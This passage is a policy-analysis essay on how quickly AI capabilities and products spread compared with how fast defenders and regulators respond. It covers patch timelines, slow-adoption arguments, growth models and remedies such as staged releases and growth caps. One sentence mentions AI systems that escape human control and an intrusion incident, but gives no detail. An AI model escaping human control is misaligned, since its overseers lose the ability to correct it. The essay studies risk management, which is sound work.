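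With a buffer, how long the defensive work takes relative to the buffer matters much more than how many customers the original model gains. If open-source models match a new ability after about six months, as CEPS estimates, the buffer is about 183 days. If software maintainers take the usual 90 days to fix a flaw and users take 43 days to install the patch, about 50 days remain to find the flaw.

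The 2026 record suggests this schedule is too optimistic for much open-source software. After 164 days, near the end of a six-month buffer, maintainers had patched at most about 39% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May. The 43-day median also excludes cases where organisations didn't finish patching.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a dangerous ability, or researchers can forecast it earlier, for example by testing how much current models help people make biological weapons. Both give defenders more time, but an earlier forecast doesn't keep anyone from using a model.

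Toner doubts that buffers will be enough if AI advances very fast and several new threats arrive together. A new technique could also make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Her argument doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control, so it offers little guidance on incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect restrictions to delay the spread of a capability by only months. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that longer delays would require governments to impose ever more intrusive controls, including on open-weight models. They want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, and cite past internet security as a precedent. Programs had for years been far better than unaided human experts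 at finding software flaws, yet defenders benefited because they could use the same programs and knew their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this transition was painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

### The argument that adoption is slow

Kapoor and Narayanan are better known for arguing that AI will change the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adjust. In their view, an ability has large effects only after four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies build it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change around them. Each stage has its own speed limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they summarise part of the argument as "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a feature in a day,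 but its effects depend on how many of them use it, for how long and for what.

They have good evidence for this. Narayanan notes in the slides *AI as Normal Technology* that about 40% of US adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The guide also criticises a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, far faster than Facebook or Netflix. Social networks grow slowly at first because they are of little use until one's friends join, and Netflix began with a limited catalogue and a subscription fee. ChatGPT's early users were also largely curious people drawn by the publicity.

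If adoption is slow, uses that change how people work should have multiples close to 1. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) states that the share of US employees using AI at work rose from 20% to 40% in two years. At that rate, the share grows 1.08-fold in 85 days. ChatGPT's weekly users, at 1.1-fold, and the handful of Uber rides booked by agents also fit the prediction. The Anthropic report forecasts that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies, but on a shorter timescale.

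Some organisations move much faster. Weekly agent requests at Uber doubled about every two months in 2026, or roughly 2.6-fold in 85 days. Pichai reported that the number of paid monthly users of Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for companies, grew 40% in the first quarter of 2026. Google didn't give the starting number, so this may be fast growth from a small base. Neither figure shows that these companies have reorganised their work, the stage Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take longest, but a fault in an agent can do damage long before then.

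Default settings are a larger exception. The guide cites the tiny share of ChatGPT users who chose a "thinking" model as evidence of slow adoption, but that share jumped within days once GPT-5 became the default. Uptake had been slow partly because of a menu that one company could change overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that new abilities now reach people instantly, whereas gradual deployment used to give people time to decide whether to adopt a technology.

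Attackers are an exception for another reason. Kapoor and Narayanan write that someone who wants to cause harm doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything, and their argument about misuse relies on the balance between attack and defence. Their essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees that jobs will change slowly but fears that AI will quickly become dangerous in many areas. The slow-adoption argument is therefore strong for employment and business practice, but much weaker for hacking or a faulty default model.

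Future systems might also remove some of the limits on how fast AI spreads. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that very capable AI could adapt to an organisation, learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems. Opponents answer that legal approval, liability and new infrastructure would take time however capable the system is. Current data can't settle this because, as the review notes, a lack of large economic effects is consistent with both slow adoption and the early years of a technology that later transforms the economy, as electricity did. *Lab vs. Life* examines a related claim, that each new generation of AI has to wait until people have widely deployed the last one and learned from it. One objection is that a system with strong general skills might need much less of this feedback.

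### Published models of growth and response

Few researchers have modeled deployment and response together. Kim does so with a pair of S-curves, while *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives only an inequality and estimates neither side.

*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) finds that even models of AI adoption alone are rare. One study it describes modeled adoption as an epidemic among more than 380,000 companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Another, at a US university, found that adoption outpaced classical benchmarks by a factor of 2.34. If that factor applied to speed, a technology that would normally double its users in a year would do so in about five months, and its users would grow 1.5-fold instead of 1.2-fold during an 85-day delay. A single university is weak evidence for the rest of the economy. As the paper describes them, these models don't include a regulator or developer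 that responds to a problem, whereas the simulations of computer worms did include a response.

### Comparing the remedies

In a hypothetical case, a model has a fault from the day it is released, detection takes 60 days, and everything after detection takes another 25. The table shows how much of the exposure over those 85 days each remedy would prevent for an agent that grows like DeepSeek's, a service that grows like Google's API traffic, and a new default model with a constant audience.

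| Remedy | Doubling every 16 days | Doubling every 167 days | Constant audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault in 30 days instead of 60 | 75% | 39% | 35% |
| Halve the 25 days after detection | 43% | 17% | 15% |
| Hold the footprint to twice its starting size | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| Start with 1% of the audience and double the share every week | 11% | 39% | 43% |

A cap on growth works best for the fast-growing agent, but by day 85 the developer would be turning away 95% of the people who wanted to use it. The developer would turn away almost all of them without knowing that anything was wrong. The same cap would not affect Google's traffic, which would not double in 85 days anyway.

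A staged release, by contrast, prevents little of the agent's exposure, because most of it comes in the last few weeks, when everyone already has access. For a default model, a staged release is the most effective of the four, and it works much better when the developer reacts quickly. If the developer reacted in five days, it would prevent about 99% of the exposure, because fewer than 2% of users would have the faulty model when it was removed. This assumes that the small group with early access reveals the fault as quickly as the whole audience would, which is unlikely for a rare fault.

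Whether faster detection or faster decisions would help more depends on which took longer to begin with. Faster detection would have helped Anthropic most, but the Commission had almost no detection time to save because the companies told it about the summer's incidents.

Another remedy is to make each day of exposure less harmful without reacting any faster. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends this because controlling who develops and uses AI becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and because restrictions also block beneficial uses. Halving the harm per user-day halves the total harm whatever the growth rate. For the agent that doubles every 16 days, this reduces harm about as much as responding 16 days sooner, and for the default model, as much as responding 42 days sooner. Preparations such as tested backups are therefore especially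 valuable for products that already have many users.

### Letting AI do part of the work

AI can shorten a response only as far as the remaining human steps allow. If it can do a share p of the work and does that share s times as fast, the new reaction time is

R × (1 − p + p/s)

If AI could do half of an 85-day response ten times as fast, the response would take 47 days, and DeepSeek's agent would grow at most 7.6-fold instead of 40-fold. Even infinitely fast AI would shorten the response only to 42.5 days. A regulator could use AI to read documents, compare a company's account with its technical records and draft questions, but not to shorten the 21 days that EU law gives a company to answer the Commission's findings.

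AI can search records far faster than people can. A Claude model reviewed 9.2 million records for signs of further break-ins at Anthropic, which would take one person about 77 years of full-time work at one minute per record. Toner thinks the newest models could also help somewhat in defending against attackers who use older ones, but only if companies build them into widely used security products in time.

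A fast search can do harm if people trust it too much, because it can miss something serious, as Anthropic's first search missed the January break-in. Suppose AI cuts the reaction time from 85 days to 20 in nine cases out of ten but misses the tenth, which then takes 170 days because everyone believes the search is complete. If usage doubles every 58 days, average exposure still falls by about half. The missed case accounts for nearly three-quarters of the remaining exposure, so it is worth using some of the time AI saves to recheck the records it cleared.
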